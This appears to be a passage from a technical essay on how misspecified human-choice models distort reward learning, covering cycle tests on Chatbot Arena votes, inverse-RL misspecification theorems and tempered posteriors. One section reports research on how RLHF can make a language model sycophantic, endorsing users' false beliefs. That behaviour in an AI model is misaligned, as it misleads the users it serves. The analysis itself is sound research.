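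In the three-answer example, the sum is $0.4 + 2.0 - 0.4 = 2.0$. For the two pooled annotators, with three options spaced one unit apart, it is $1.23 + 1.23 - 1.76 = 0.70$. The four-answer example with flipped labels has no cycles, so it passes automatically even though its ranking is wrong.

When the sums are not zero, fitting the model still produces a reward. Xing shows that if the log odds are small, this reward is close to a weighted least-squares fit:

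$$r^{\dagger} \approx \arg\min_r \sum_{(i,j)} \rho_{ij}\,\big[\lambda_{ij} - (r_i - r_j)\big]^2 = (B^{\top} W B)^{+} B^{\top} W \lambda.$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons in the dataset that are between $i$ and $j$, and $W$ is the diagonal matrix of these shares. The matrix $B$ has one row per pair, with a 1 for the first option and a −1 for the second. The superscript + denotes a pseudo-inverse, needed because adding a constant to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged. The formula projects the observed log odds onto the set of log odds that some reward could produce.

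With three equally frequent pairs, the projection subtracts a third of the cycle sum from each log odds. In the three-answer example, this gives rewards of 1.07 for A and 1.33 for B, compared with 0.98 and 1.11 from the exact fit. The approximation is therefore reasonable even though one log odds is as large as 2.

Because of the weights in the formula, the best-fitting reward depends on which pairs the dataset contains. When the cycle sums are zero, the leftover is zero whatever the weights, and the choice of pairs matters only through noise. Otherwise, showing people one pair more often pulls the fitted rewards towards that pair's log odds. Frauen and colleagues define their Bradley-Terry scores by a similar projection, but they give every pair the same weight, so their scores do not depend on which pairs a website showed most. They also allow other scores, such as the Borda score, which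 is an option's average probability of beating the others. These scores can rank options differently when preferences contain cycles, and the votes alone cannot show which ranking is right.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing tested the cycle condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. The dataset had 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped the ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Linking 32 models takes 31 pairs, and each of the other 43 pairs closes a cycle, so the data could violate the condition in 43 independent ways.

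Xing next estimated the log odds for each pair, adding half a vote to each side so that a unanimous result would not give an infinite value. Xing then split the log odds into the part that a single score per model could explain and a cyclic remainder. The remainder accounted for 4.2% of the weighted sum of squares, compared with 31% in the three-answer example.

Random variation in the votes would produce some remainder even if the model were right. To find out how much, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the data, used it to simulate 2,000 sets of votes with the same number of votes per pair, and repeated the calculation on each. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% one time in twenty. Under the fitted model, the probability of a share at least as large as the real one was 0.008.

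This is fairly strong evidence that no single score per model explains the votes, but the misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed vote shares, and only about 0.0013 bits remain after a rough correction for noise. For comparison, a fair coin flip carries one bit. Xing also derives that, when log odds are small, this loss is an eighth of the weighted mean square of the cyclic remainder. That formula gives 0.0038 bits here, close to the actual 0.0034.

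The result depends partly on how Xing prepared the data. Lowering the minimum to 50 votes per pair gives a probability of 0.046, and raising it to 200 gives 0.008 again. Counting ties as half a win for each side raises the probability to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the effect is no longer significant when the data also include rarely compared pairs. No individual cycle stands out, given how many there are.

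The test has a more serious limitation for reward learning because each item it compares is a language model, and the votes cover many different prompts. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of prompt. On the first kind, model A gives the best answers, then B, then C. On the second kind the order is B, C, A, and on the third it is C, A, B. If people nearly always pick the better answer, A beats B about two times in three, and so does B against C and C against A. The cycle sum is about 2.1, yet a reward model that scores individual answers could predict almost every vote. Xing acknowledges that combining prompts and voters can create cycles, and says the result is consistent with uneven attention but could have other explanations. The test is evidence against ranking chatbots by one number, but only indirect evidence about reward models.

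### Running the test on reward-learning data

A dataset with only two answers per prompt contains no cycles among answers, so it cannot fail the test. To test a reward model's data, the designer therefore usually has to collect more. The designer would take a sample of prompts, write or generate at least three answers to each, and ask many people to judge every pair. Each pair should go to the same mix of annotators, in random order.

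The test needs many votes. When a pair is close to evenly matched, the standard error of its log odds is about $2/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ votes, and the standard error of the sum around a cycle of three pairs is about $3.5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ votes per pair. To have an 80% chance of detecting a cycle sum of 1 at the 5% level, a designer would need about 95 votes per pair, or about 590 for a cycle sum of 0.4. A designer who combines many prompts into one cyclic share, as Xing combined pairs of models, can collect fewer votes on each prompt.

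Xing's simulation also assumes that votes are independent. If a few annotators cast most of the votes, the real noise will be larger than the simulated noise, and the test may reject a correct model. In that case, the simulated votes should have the same correlations as the real ones.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that the choice model is right, because several errors leave the cycle sums at zero. The next table lists these errors, with a more direct check for each.

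| Error | Effect on cycle sums | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong constant β | None | Ask questions for which the designer already knows the reward gap |
| Repeated or correlated labels | None on average, but more noise than the simulation allows for | Compare the variation between annotators with what independent votes would give |
| Flipped labels | Usually not zero when some gaps are large | Include questions with one obviously better answer, and count the mistakes |
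| Attention that varies between comparisons | Usually not zero | Give annotators more time or expert help on some pairs, and see whether the log odds change |
| Bias towards a feature of the answer | None | Compare answers of equal merit that differ only in that feature |

Feature bias is the most worrying error because it can change the ranking even when the model fits the votes perfectly. More votes of the same kind will not reveal it, so the designer has to know which features to suspect and have an independent way to judge merit.

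### How far a small error can move the reward

No choice model will pass every check, so it matters how much harm a small error can do. Hong and colleagues illustrate their pessimistic result with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter $\theta$ determines the reward, with high numbers earning more when $\theta$ is near 1 and low numbers earning more when it is near 0. The person follows the assumed model, except that if $\theta$ is below 0.001, they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around one particular number, in this case 1. The narrower the interval, the smaller the divergence between the person and the model. But a learner that sees the person choose 1 will infer that $\theta$ is near 1 when it is near 0. The divergence is small because it averages over everything the person might have chosen, but the only observation falls in the interval where the model is wrong.

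Such cases cannot arise under the strong concavity condition in their optimistic result. If $c$ is the least curvature that the condition guarantees, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{real human} \,\|\, \text{assumed model})\big],$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred parameter vector and $\theta^*$ the true one.

The theorem is about demonstrations, but curvature plays a similar role for comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$, the curvature for a pair is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. It is 0.25 for an even match but only 0.045 when the rewards differ by 3, so errors of a few percentage points matter most where people almost always agree. For example, if the divergence for one pair is 0.01 nats, the real log odds can differ from the model's by about 0.3 for an even match,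 but by as much as 0.9 when the model's log odds are 3. In the latter case, people choose the better answer 97.9% of the time and the model predicts 95.3%.

Hong and colleagues' experiments support the optimistic result. They simulated demonstrators who underestimated the chance of slipping on a grid, cared too little about later rewards, or had not finished learning a game called Lunar Lander. They also trained a policy to imitate ten real players of the game. In all the tests, smaller divergences went with smaller reward errors. However, the learner inferred only one number in each test, either the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. A reward model has far more parameters, so human bias can distort it in more ways.

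In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study which errors in the choice model do no harm when inferring rewards from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning). They assume unlimited data and a learner that finds a reward under which its model reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. The most relevant model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's expected total reward if the person acts optimally afterwards.

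For this model, they prove that the learner will rank all possible policies correctly only if the person is also Boltzmann-rational, though perhaps with a different $\beta$. Many more errors are tolerable if the learned reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the intended one. This is guaranteed if and only if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption.

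A similar rule applies to comparisons. If all the cycle sums are zero, the fitted reward ranks each compared pair as the majority does, so it ranks those pairs correctly exactly when the majorities are right. If any sum is not zero, the fitted reward can misrank a pair even when every majority is right. An advantage of comparisons over demonstrations is that the learner can sometimes tell from a poor fit that the choice model is wrong, because the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit every set of comparisons. Demonstrations never provide this evidence, since the Boltzmann model can reproduce any behaviour in which every action has positive probability.

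In a later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider small but nonzero errors in the reward. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, by how differently the rewards rank policies. They prove that for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can produce a distance of 1. They note that the proof relies on rewards that are almost zero everywhere, which are unlikely in practice. Comparisons show the same effect on a smaller scale, since moving the vote between two nearly equal answers from 50.5% to 49.5% reverses their order.

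Their result about time preferences is more troubling. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts future rewards, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the two rewards, and rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, bound the effect of a wrong discount rate by the size of the mistake. The results differ because Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, including many that lead to identical behaviour under one discount rate but not under another, while Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward. In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold for a restricted set of rewards. The problem also matters less when people compare two finished answers, because the learner does not have to model how they plan ahead.

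### A fitted reward that reverses the annotators' bias

When the Bradley-Terry model does not fit, annotators can lean towards one kind of answer without the learned reward leaning the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows this with an example about sycophancy, which here means endorsing a user's false belief. A prompt has four possible answers, of which *a* and *b* agree with the user's mistake and *c* and *d* correct it. The language model produces *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time, respectively. The next table gives the share of people who prefer the agreeing answer in each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer.

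| | Against *c* | Against *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| *b* | 35.6% | 98.0% |

The average log odds, weighted by how often each pair would occur, is 0.316 in favour of agreement. Yet the best-fitting reward is on average 0.066 lower for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Swapping the labels "agree" and "correct" gives a case where annotators lean towards correction but the best-fitting reward is higher on average for agreeing answers.

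The example is extreme. People prefer the correcting answer in three of the four mixed pairs, and the average is positive only because the preference between *b* and *d* is so strong. The preferences also form a strong cycle, in which *c* beats *b*, *b* beats *d* 98% of the time, and *d* beats *c* 94% of the time. The cycle sum is about 7.3, and there is no evidence of cycles that large in the Arena votes.

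Shapira and colleagues also bound how far the fitted reward can depart from the annotators' bias. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in the model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs, and suppose that all the real and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$. The reward gap in favour of agreement is then at least the annotators' average log odds minus $\varepsilon / [\delta(1-\delta)]$. With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the subtracted term is 0.22, so the reward will favour agreement whenever the annotators' average log odds in favour of it exceed 0.22.

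If the model fits perfectly, the reward gap equals the annotators' bias. A better choice model would prevent the reversal in the four-answer example, but it would not stop a reward model from learning that people like agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They used different instructions to generate the two sets, so some of the gap may reflect style. It is also unclear from the scores whether the preference for agreement came from the annotators or from a poor fit to their choices.

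## What tempering leaves unchanged

Flipped labels, uneven attention and annotators' preference for long answers can change which reward best fits people's choices. Tempering with a fixed exponent does not correct any of these errors, because the best-fitting reward is the same at every exponent.

### Why the best-fitting reward stays where it is

Tempering multiplies the log likelihood of every reward by the same positive constant $\eta$. This makes the log likelihood steeper or flatter but does not change the ranking of rewards, so the maximum likelihood reward is the same for every positive exponent.

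The same holds for the reward on which the posterior settles. With tempering, the log odds between two candidates approach

$$\log\frac{p_\eta(r_1 \mid D)}{p_\eta(r_2 \mid D)} \;\approx\; \log\frac{p(r_1)}{p(r_2)} + \eta\, n\,\big[K(r_2) - K(r_1)\big],$$

where $K$ is again the average divergence from people's real choices to the model's predictions. The exponent affects how fast the last term grows, but not its sign. At $\eta = 0.1$, the learner needs ten times as many comparisons to reach the same odds, so in the earlier three-answer example it becomes as sure of the wrong order after 100,000 comparisons as ordinary updating does after 10,000.

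The argument applies to any loss, not just log loss. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that multiplying a loss by a constant changes the uncertainty but not the parameter the learner learns about. Jewson adds that a poor prior matters less as data accumulate, but more data generally cannot fix a wrong likelihood. With a fixed exponent below 1, the prior's influence still fades, but more slowly.

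### The large-sample theorem

Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations*, prove a more precise version for models with a fixed number of parameters. Let $\hat r$ be the maximum likelihood reward, and let $V$ be the curvature of the log likelihood per comparison at the best-fitting reward $r^\dagger$. For a fixed exponent, the power posterior approaches the normal distribution

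$$N\!\left(\hat r,\; \frac{V^{-1}}{\eta\, n}\right).$$

The centre does not depend on $\eta$, and the variance is the ordinary posterior variance divided by $\eta$. The two distributions become close in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event.

The theorem extends Kleijn and van der Vaart's result for ordinary posteriors, under similar conditions. The model may be wrong and the data need not be independent, but $\hat r$ must be unique, and its sampling error around $r^\dagger$ must be roughly normal and of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Near $r^\dagger$, the tempered log likelihood is then a parabola that peaks at the same point as the untempered one but is flatter, and the prior is almost constant over the narrow region where the posterior concentrates.

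A tiny probability on very distant values can shift a mean substantially, so this result alone does not determine how the posterior mean behaves. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023), in *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation*, rule out such a shift under a slightly stronger condition. They show that the tempered posterior mean has the same limiting distribution as the maximum likelihood estimate, and conclude that tempering may make the posterior distribution more robust but not its mean. If a system scores answers by their posterior mean reward, then with enough data each answer's score will be nearly the same whichever fixed exponent is used.

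A wider posterior around the wrong centre can still be an improvement. Avella Medina and colleagues measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the learner's posterior and the one that a correct model would give. They assume that the learner's model is wrong with a small probability, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Let $c$ be the limit of $n$ times that probability, and let $r_0$ be the true value of a single parameter. The exponent that minimises the expected divergence then approaches

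$$\eta = \frac{1}{1 + c\,V\,(r_0 - r^\dagger)^2}.$$

If $c\,V\,(r_0 - r^\dagger)^2$ is 9, the best exponent is 0.1, and the expected divergence falls from 4.5 under ordinary updating to 1.15. All of this improvement comes from the tempered posterior being wider, because both posteriors have the same centre.

### The three-answer example in full

Xing's example shows how the extra width affects a wrong ranking. The intended rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The rationality coefficient is $\varepsilon$ for A versus B, $\varepsilon/2$ for A versus C, and $5\varepsilon$ for B versus C. Multiplying these coefficients by the reward gaps of 1, 2 and 1 gives log odds of $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$ and $5\varepsilon$.

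Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.4, the value in the earlier table, to 0.1 brings the choices closer to even, which makes the approximations below more accurate. People prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, A to C 52.5% and B to C 62.2%, so the majority is right about every pair.

Set C's reward to zero and write $x$ and $y$ for the fitted rewards of A and B. At the best fit, the model predicts the right number of wins for each answer. If the three pairs are equally common, this means

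$$\sigma(x-y) + \sigma(x) = 2\,\sigma(\varepsilon), \qquad \sigma(y-x) + \sigma(y) = \sigma(-\varepsilon) + \sigma(5\varepsilon).$$

For small $t$, $\sigma(t)$ is close to $1/2 + t/4$. Substituting this gives $2x - y = 2\varepsilon$ and $2y - x = 4\varepsilon$, so $x = 8\varepsilon/3$ and $y = 10\varepsilon/3$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the fitted rewards are 0.267 for A and 0.333 for B, which puts B ahead by 0.067.

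Suppose each reward has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learner sees $n = 40{,}000$ comparisons in exactly these proportions. The posterior follows in three steps.

1. When choices are nearly even, the log likelihood of one comparison has a curvature of about 1/4 in the reward gap. Each pair supplies $n/3$ comparisons. If $u_A$, $u_B$ and $u_C$ are the distances of the three rewards from their fitted values, the tempered log likelihood therefore falls by $\frac{\eta n}{24}\big[(u_A-u_B)^2 + (u_A-u_C)^2 + (u_B-u_C)^2\big]$.
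2. Only differences matter, so the distances can be shifted to sum to zero. The sum in brackets then equals $3(u_A^2 + u_B^2 + u_C^2)$, which means that the data contribute a precision (the inverse of a variance) of $s = \eta n/4$. The prior contributes a precision of 1.
3. The posterior mean of B's lead over A is the fitted lead multiplied by $s/(1+s)$. Its variance is $2/(1+s)$, because the lead is a difference between two rewards.

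The probability that the learner gives to the wrong order is therefore

$$P(B \text{ above } A) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.0667\, s}{\sqrt{2(1+s)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| $\eta$ | $s$ | Mean lead of B | Standard deviation | Probability that B is above A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.067 | 0.014 | 0.999999 |
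| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.067 | 0.045 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.066 | 0.141 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.061 | 0.426 | 0.56 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.033 | 1.000 | 0.51 |

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model without the straight-line approximation gives B a lead of 0.064 instead of 0.067. The probability is then 0.999997 at $\eta = 1$ and 0.67 at $\eta = 0.01$.

Tempering removes almost all of the false confidence, but the probability of the wrong order never falls below one half. This can be proved without approximation. If B is ahead of A by $d$ in some set of rewards, swapping their two values leaves the prior probability unchanged, because the prior treats A and B alike. Since A and B each face C equally often, the swap lowers the log likelihood by $d$ times B's lead over A in total wins. That lead is about 634, so the rewards before the swap are $e^{634\,\eta d}$ times as probable as those after it, a factor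 greater than 1 for every positive $\eta$. Therefore, for every reward function that ranks A above B, swapping the two values gives a more probable one that ranks B above A.

A learner at $\eta = 0.01$ has good reason to ask for more evidence before it acts on the ranking. But more comparisons of the same kind will make it confident again. After four million comparisons, it is as sure of the wrong order as a learner using ordinary updating was after 40,000.

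### Why predictions barely change

A learner can also predict the next choice by averaging the model's probability of that choice over its posterior on rewards. In the three-answer example, the predicted chance that the next person prefers A to B is 48.33% at $\eta = 1$ and 48.36% at $\eta = 0.01$. The real chance is 52.5%. Making the exponent a hundred times smaller greatly changes the learner's confidence in the ranking but moves the prediction by only 0.03 percentage points.

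McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that this is typical of moderate and large samples. As the sample grows, the total variation distance between the tempered prediction and the "plug-in" prediction, which uses only the maximum likelihood estimate, goes to zero for all exponents in any fixed range with a positive lower limit. They assume that the posterior concentrates and that the model's predictions vary smoothly with its parameters, but not that the model is correct. Once the posterior is narrow, all the parameter values with appreciable probability make nearly the same predictions, so averaging over them more or less widely barely changes the result.

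In one simulation, they estimated the mean of a normal distribution from 1,000 simulated datasets, with exponents from 0.01 to 100. The distance between the predicted and true distributions was almost the same for all exponents above a threshold that seemed to shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$. They found the same pattern in a linear regression with a wrong model.

For some models, a posterior predictive check gives no information about the exponent at any sample size. This check compares the observed data with data simulated from the posterior. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in a Gaussian linear model with known variance, the check's p-value is the same for every exponent.

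The exponent can matter more in small samples. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B and the learner asks five people. There is a 17% chance that all five choose A. The maximum likelihood estimate of the reward gap between A and B is then infinite, which implies that nobody will ever choose B. Averaging over a posterior with a sensible prior avoids this. In a similar experiment with yes-or-no outcomes, McLatchie and colleagues found that the exponent still affected predictions for some datasets of 100 observations. This could matter for reward learning, where a dataset may contain only one comparison for each prompt, although a reward model also learns from other prompts. They note that Bayesian neural networks never meet their assumptions, so the theorem does not directly cover large neural reward models.

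When the model is wrong, its best-fitting version gives miscalibrated probabilities, and McLatchie and colleagues conclude that tempering the likelihood is not enough to correct them. They point to Wu and Martin's (2021) proposal, in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, to temper the model's predictions as well as the posterior. For a choice between two options, tempering the predicted probabilities and rescaling them is the same as lowering the rationality coefficient. This moves predictions towards 50%, which helps if they are too extreme, but never past it, so B would remain the predicted favourite over A.

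### Exponents that shrink as the data grow

Some methods for choosing the exponent from data pick smaller values as the dataset grows, and the theorem for fixed exponents does not cover them. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) extend the theory to these cases and find thresholds at the rates $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/n$.

A one-parameter calculation shows where they come from. Near its peak, the log posterior is roughly $-\frac{1}{2}\eta n V (r - \hat r)^2 + \log p(r)$. Setting its slope to zero puts the peak at about

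$$\hat r + \frac{1}{\eta\, n\, V}\,\frac{d \log p}{dr}(\hat r).$$

The prior therefore moves the estimate by an amount of order $1/(\eta n)$, while the sampling error of $\hat r$ is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The prior's effect is smaller than the sampling error when $\eta$ is much larger than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Even for smaller $\eta$, the prior's effect goes to zero as long as $\eta n$ grows without limit.

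| How the exponent shrinks | What happens to the posterior | What happens to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| More slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$ | It settles on the best-fitting reward | It differs from the maximum likelihood estimate by less than the sampling error |
| Faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ but more slowly than $1/n$ | It settles on the best-fitting reward | The prior's effect exceeds the sampling error, but it still vanishes |
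| In proportion to $1/n$ | It keeps a fixed width | The prior has a lasting effect |

Ray and colleagues illustrate the first threshold with logistic regression, the form that the Bradley-Terry model takes when the reward is a weighted sum of features. They multiplied the difference between the posterior mean and the maximum likelihood estimate by $\sqrt{n}$. This scaled difference shrank to zero when the exponent fell as $n^{-1/4}$, stayed roughly constant at $n^{-1/2}$ and grew at $n^{-3/4}$. The model was correct in this simulation, so the experiment shows how strongly the prior affects the estimate but not whether the prior improves it.

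For the second threshold, they show that the normal approximation can fail when the exponent $\eta$ falls in proportion to $1/n$. In a family of standard models, the limiting posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior, so it is normal only if the prior is. Because $\eta n$ approaches a constant, the data never count for more than a fixed number of observations. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior, whose exponent is $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$, is an example.

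These thresholds are rates, not exact cut-offs. With a fixed exponent of 0.01 or even 0.001, a growing dataset still leads the learner to the best-fitting reward. To prevent this, the exponent has to keep falling about as fast as the dataset grows.

### When the prior is better than the data

A small exponent does change the estimate when the prior still matters, by moving it towards the prior. This reduces the bias only if the prior is closer to the truth than the biased data are, or if the prior is wrong in the opposite direction.

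Suppose the learner wants to know one reward gap. The prior for the gap has variance $\tau^2$, and its mean differs from the intended gap by $a$. The best-fitting gap differs from the intended one by $b$. With $n$ fairly even, independent comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate has a sampling variance of about $4/n$. The tempered posterior mean gives weight $w$ to this estimate and $1-w$ to the prior mean, where

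$$w = \frac{\eta n}{\eta n + 4/\tau^2}.$$

Its expected squared error is

$$\text{error}(w) \approx \big[(1-w)\,a + w\,b\big]^2 + \frac{4w^2}{n}.$$

The term in brackets is the bias. Lowering $\eta$ lowers $w$, which replaces some of the data's error with the prior's.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is 200 words longer, and annotators' preference for length adds 0.5 to the log odds that they choose it. The intended gap is zero, so $b = 0.5$. The next table gives the root mean squared error after 1,000 comparisons for three priors.

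| Error of the prior mean | All weight on the data | Half on each | All weight on the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the prior is better than the data, so the best choice is to ignore the data. In the second, the prior is biased in the same direction as the annotators but more strongly, so tempering makes the estimate worse. In the third, the two errors happen to cancel, but the learner would need to know both to choose this weight deliberately. With a prior variance of 1, giving half the weight to the prior requires $\eta n = 4$, or an exponent of 0.004.

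A bias like $b$ can arise when the model omits something that affects people's choices. Avella Medina and colleagues work through a linear regression in which an omitted variable is correlated with an included one. Suppose the model includes how detailed an answer is but omits its length, both variables have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. If the effect of length is 0.6, the best-fitting coefficient on detail is too high by $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. Tempering gives this biased coefficient less weight relative to the prior mean. Ray and colleagues note that, with a normal prior centred at zero, the tempered mean is the ridge regression estimate, with a penalty on large coefficients proportional to $1/(\eta n)$. A stronger prior would have the same effect, since $w$ depends on $\eta$ and $\tau^2$ only through their product.

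In the three-answer example, the prior treats A and B as equal, so moving towards it reduces B's false lead but never puts A ahead. A prior that favours A could reverse the ranking. If A's prior mean is 0.2 higher than B's and the prior variances are still 1, the posterior mean of A's lead is $(0.2 - 0.0667\,s)/(1+s)$, which is positive only if $s$ is below 3. This would require an exponent below 0.0003, so that the learner counts its 40,000 comparisons as fewer than 12. With 80,000 comparisons, the limit would be 0.00015.

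Better evidence from another source can play the part of the prior. Suppose experts without the length bias judge the same pair 100 times, and 10,000 comparisons come from a crowd with a bias of 0.5. Tempering only the crowd's comparisons minimises the expected squared error when

$$\eta = \frac{1}{1 + n b^2/4} \approx 0.0016.$$

With the best exponent, the crowd's 10,000 comparisons count as 16, and the typical error is 0.19. The typical error is 0.50 with ordinary updating on both sources and 0.20 with the experts' comparisons alone. Tempering therefore prevents the crowd from overwhelming the experts, but the crowd adds almost nothing to what the experts provide. A larger crowd would not help much, because the best effective number of comparisons never exceeds $4/b^2$, which is 16 here.

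Statisticians use a similar method, the power prior, to combine historical and current data. It tempers only the historical likelihood. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) derives the best exponent from the size of the historical dataset and how much it differs from the current one. The exponent is 1 when the two fully agree. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) treats the exponent as uncertain. One of its methods chooses a prior for the exponent that keeps the squared error low both when the datasets agree and when they differ by the largest tolerable amount. In both approaches, the current data provide a standard for judging the historical data.

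A learner with only one set of comparisons has no such standard. Xing proves that any reward function can explain a given set of choice probabilities if each pair may have its own default, a tendency to pick one option regardless of merit. In the three-answer example, rewards of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, with a rationality coefficient of 0.1 for every pair, predict log odds of −0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.2 for B over C. Adding defaults of 0.2, 0 and 0.3 respectively reproduces the observed log odds exactly. The learner therefore cannot tell from the choices whether A or B is better, and a prior that favours A has to rest on other evidence.

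## Where tempering improves the estimate

The argument so far has assumed that the posterior has concentrated on the best-fitting reward. This can take far more data when the model is wrong than when it is correct, and until it happens the ordinary posterior may favour much worse rewards. Tempering can reduce the amount of data needed. The best-known demonstration comes from regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a choice.

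### A regression with half the points noiseless

In the main experiment that Grünwald and van Ommen published in 2017, a learner predicts an outcome from up to 50 input variables by averaging over 51 linear models. The first model uses no inputs, the second uses only the first input, and so on. Only the first four inputs affect the outcome, each with a coefficient of 0.1. Each simulated data point has a 50% chance of having all its inputs and its outcome set to exactly zero. Otherwise, the inputs are random and the outcome includes noise with a variance of 1/20.

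All 51 models assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere, so all of them are wrong. The mistake looks harmless because the best-fitting model still has the right four coefficients, and its noise variance of 1/40 is the average over the two kinds of points. The noiseless points might even seem helpful, since they lie exactly on the true regression line.

But as the data came in, the ordinary posterior moved to larger and larger models, which fitted the noise. According to the longer 2014 version of the paper, the learner's squared prediction error was about three times that of the best-fitting model until it had seen about 100 points, and the learner underestimated its errors. It then slowly recovered. Recovery took much longer when the learner could use 100 inputs, and Grünwald and van Ommen suspect, but did not prove, that it would never recover with an unlimited number. When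 the noise was the same for all points, ordinary updating worked very well.

They then tempered the likelihood, using the SafeBayes procedure to choose the exponent from the data. The exponent was close to 0.4 on most of 30 runs. The tempered posterior quickly concentrated on the model with four inputs. It needed about twice as many points to reach a given error as it did when the noise was constant, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information.

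*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie et al., 2024) proves that tempering barely changes predictions once the posterior has concentrated. The theorem does not apply here because the posterior had not yet concentrated.

Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose their data to cause problems for ordinary updating. The effect was smaller but still present when the easy points had a little noise. With one standard prior, ordinary updating avoided the problem until they increased the share of easy points. Common non-Bayesian ways of choosing the model size, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data.

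### How bad models can predict well together

A Bayesian learner predicts with a mixture, the average of all the models' predictions weighted by the posterior. A result that goes back to Barron in 1998 shows that, given a reasonable prior, the mixture's average log loss soon becomes almost as low as that of the best single model, even if every model is wrong. The posterior can still be far from the best model, because several bad models can predict better together than the best model does alone.

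In the regression, the overfitted models all predict values close to zero when the inputs are zero, and they disagree elsewhere. The variance of a mixture is the average variance of its components plus the variance of their means, so it is small at zero and larger elsewhere. The real noise follows a similar pattern, which no single model in the set can reproduce. Half the points are at zero, and the mixture reduces log loss there by more than its wrong averages increase it elsewhere.

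Up to about 100 data points, the mixture had a lower total log loss than the best single model. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. If the model and prior had been right, a lead as large as the one they saw at about 90 points would have had a probability below $e^{-30}$.

The mixture's low log loss hid its large squared error. For a single model with noise variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\text{average log loss} = \frac{\text{average squared error}}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2),$$

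so among models with the same variance, a lower log loss means a lower squared error. This formula does not apply to mixtures. Someone who only wanted good probabilities for the next outcome could safely use the ordinary posterior here, but someone who wanted the right coefficients could not.

Hypercompression requires a model whose set of distributions is not convex, so that some mixtures of those distributions fall outside the set. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" if some mixture is closer to the truth, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, than the best single distribution in the model, and "benign" otherwise.

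The Bradley-Terry model is not convex either. In the three-answer example, no single reward function could match the shares of 60% for A over B, 60% for A over C and 88% for B over C, but a mixture of four rankings matches them exactly. It puts 50% of its weight on A > B > C, 10% on A > C > B, 38% on B > C > A, and 2% on C > B > A. Each ranking corresponds to a Bradley-Terry model with very large gaps between the rewards, and each of these models predicts badly alone.

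The misspecification in that example is therefore bad in Grünwald and van Ommen's sense. But the problem would not last with only three rewards to learn, because thousands of the recorded choices are almost impossible under each of the four rankings, and the data soon rule all four out. A bad mixture can persist only while many different reward functions fit the data about equally well, which is more plausible for a reward model with many parameters and only one comparison per prompt.

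### The central condition

A small enough exponent removes the advantage of mixing. The central condition, which dates back to Li in 1999, makes "small enough" precise. For log loss, it holds at an exponent $\bar\eta$ if every candidate reward $r$ satisfies

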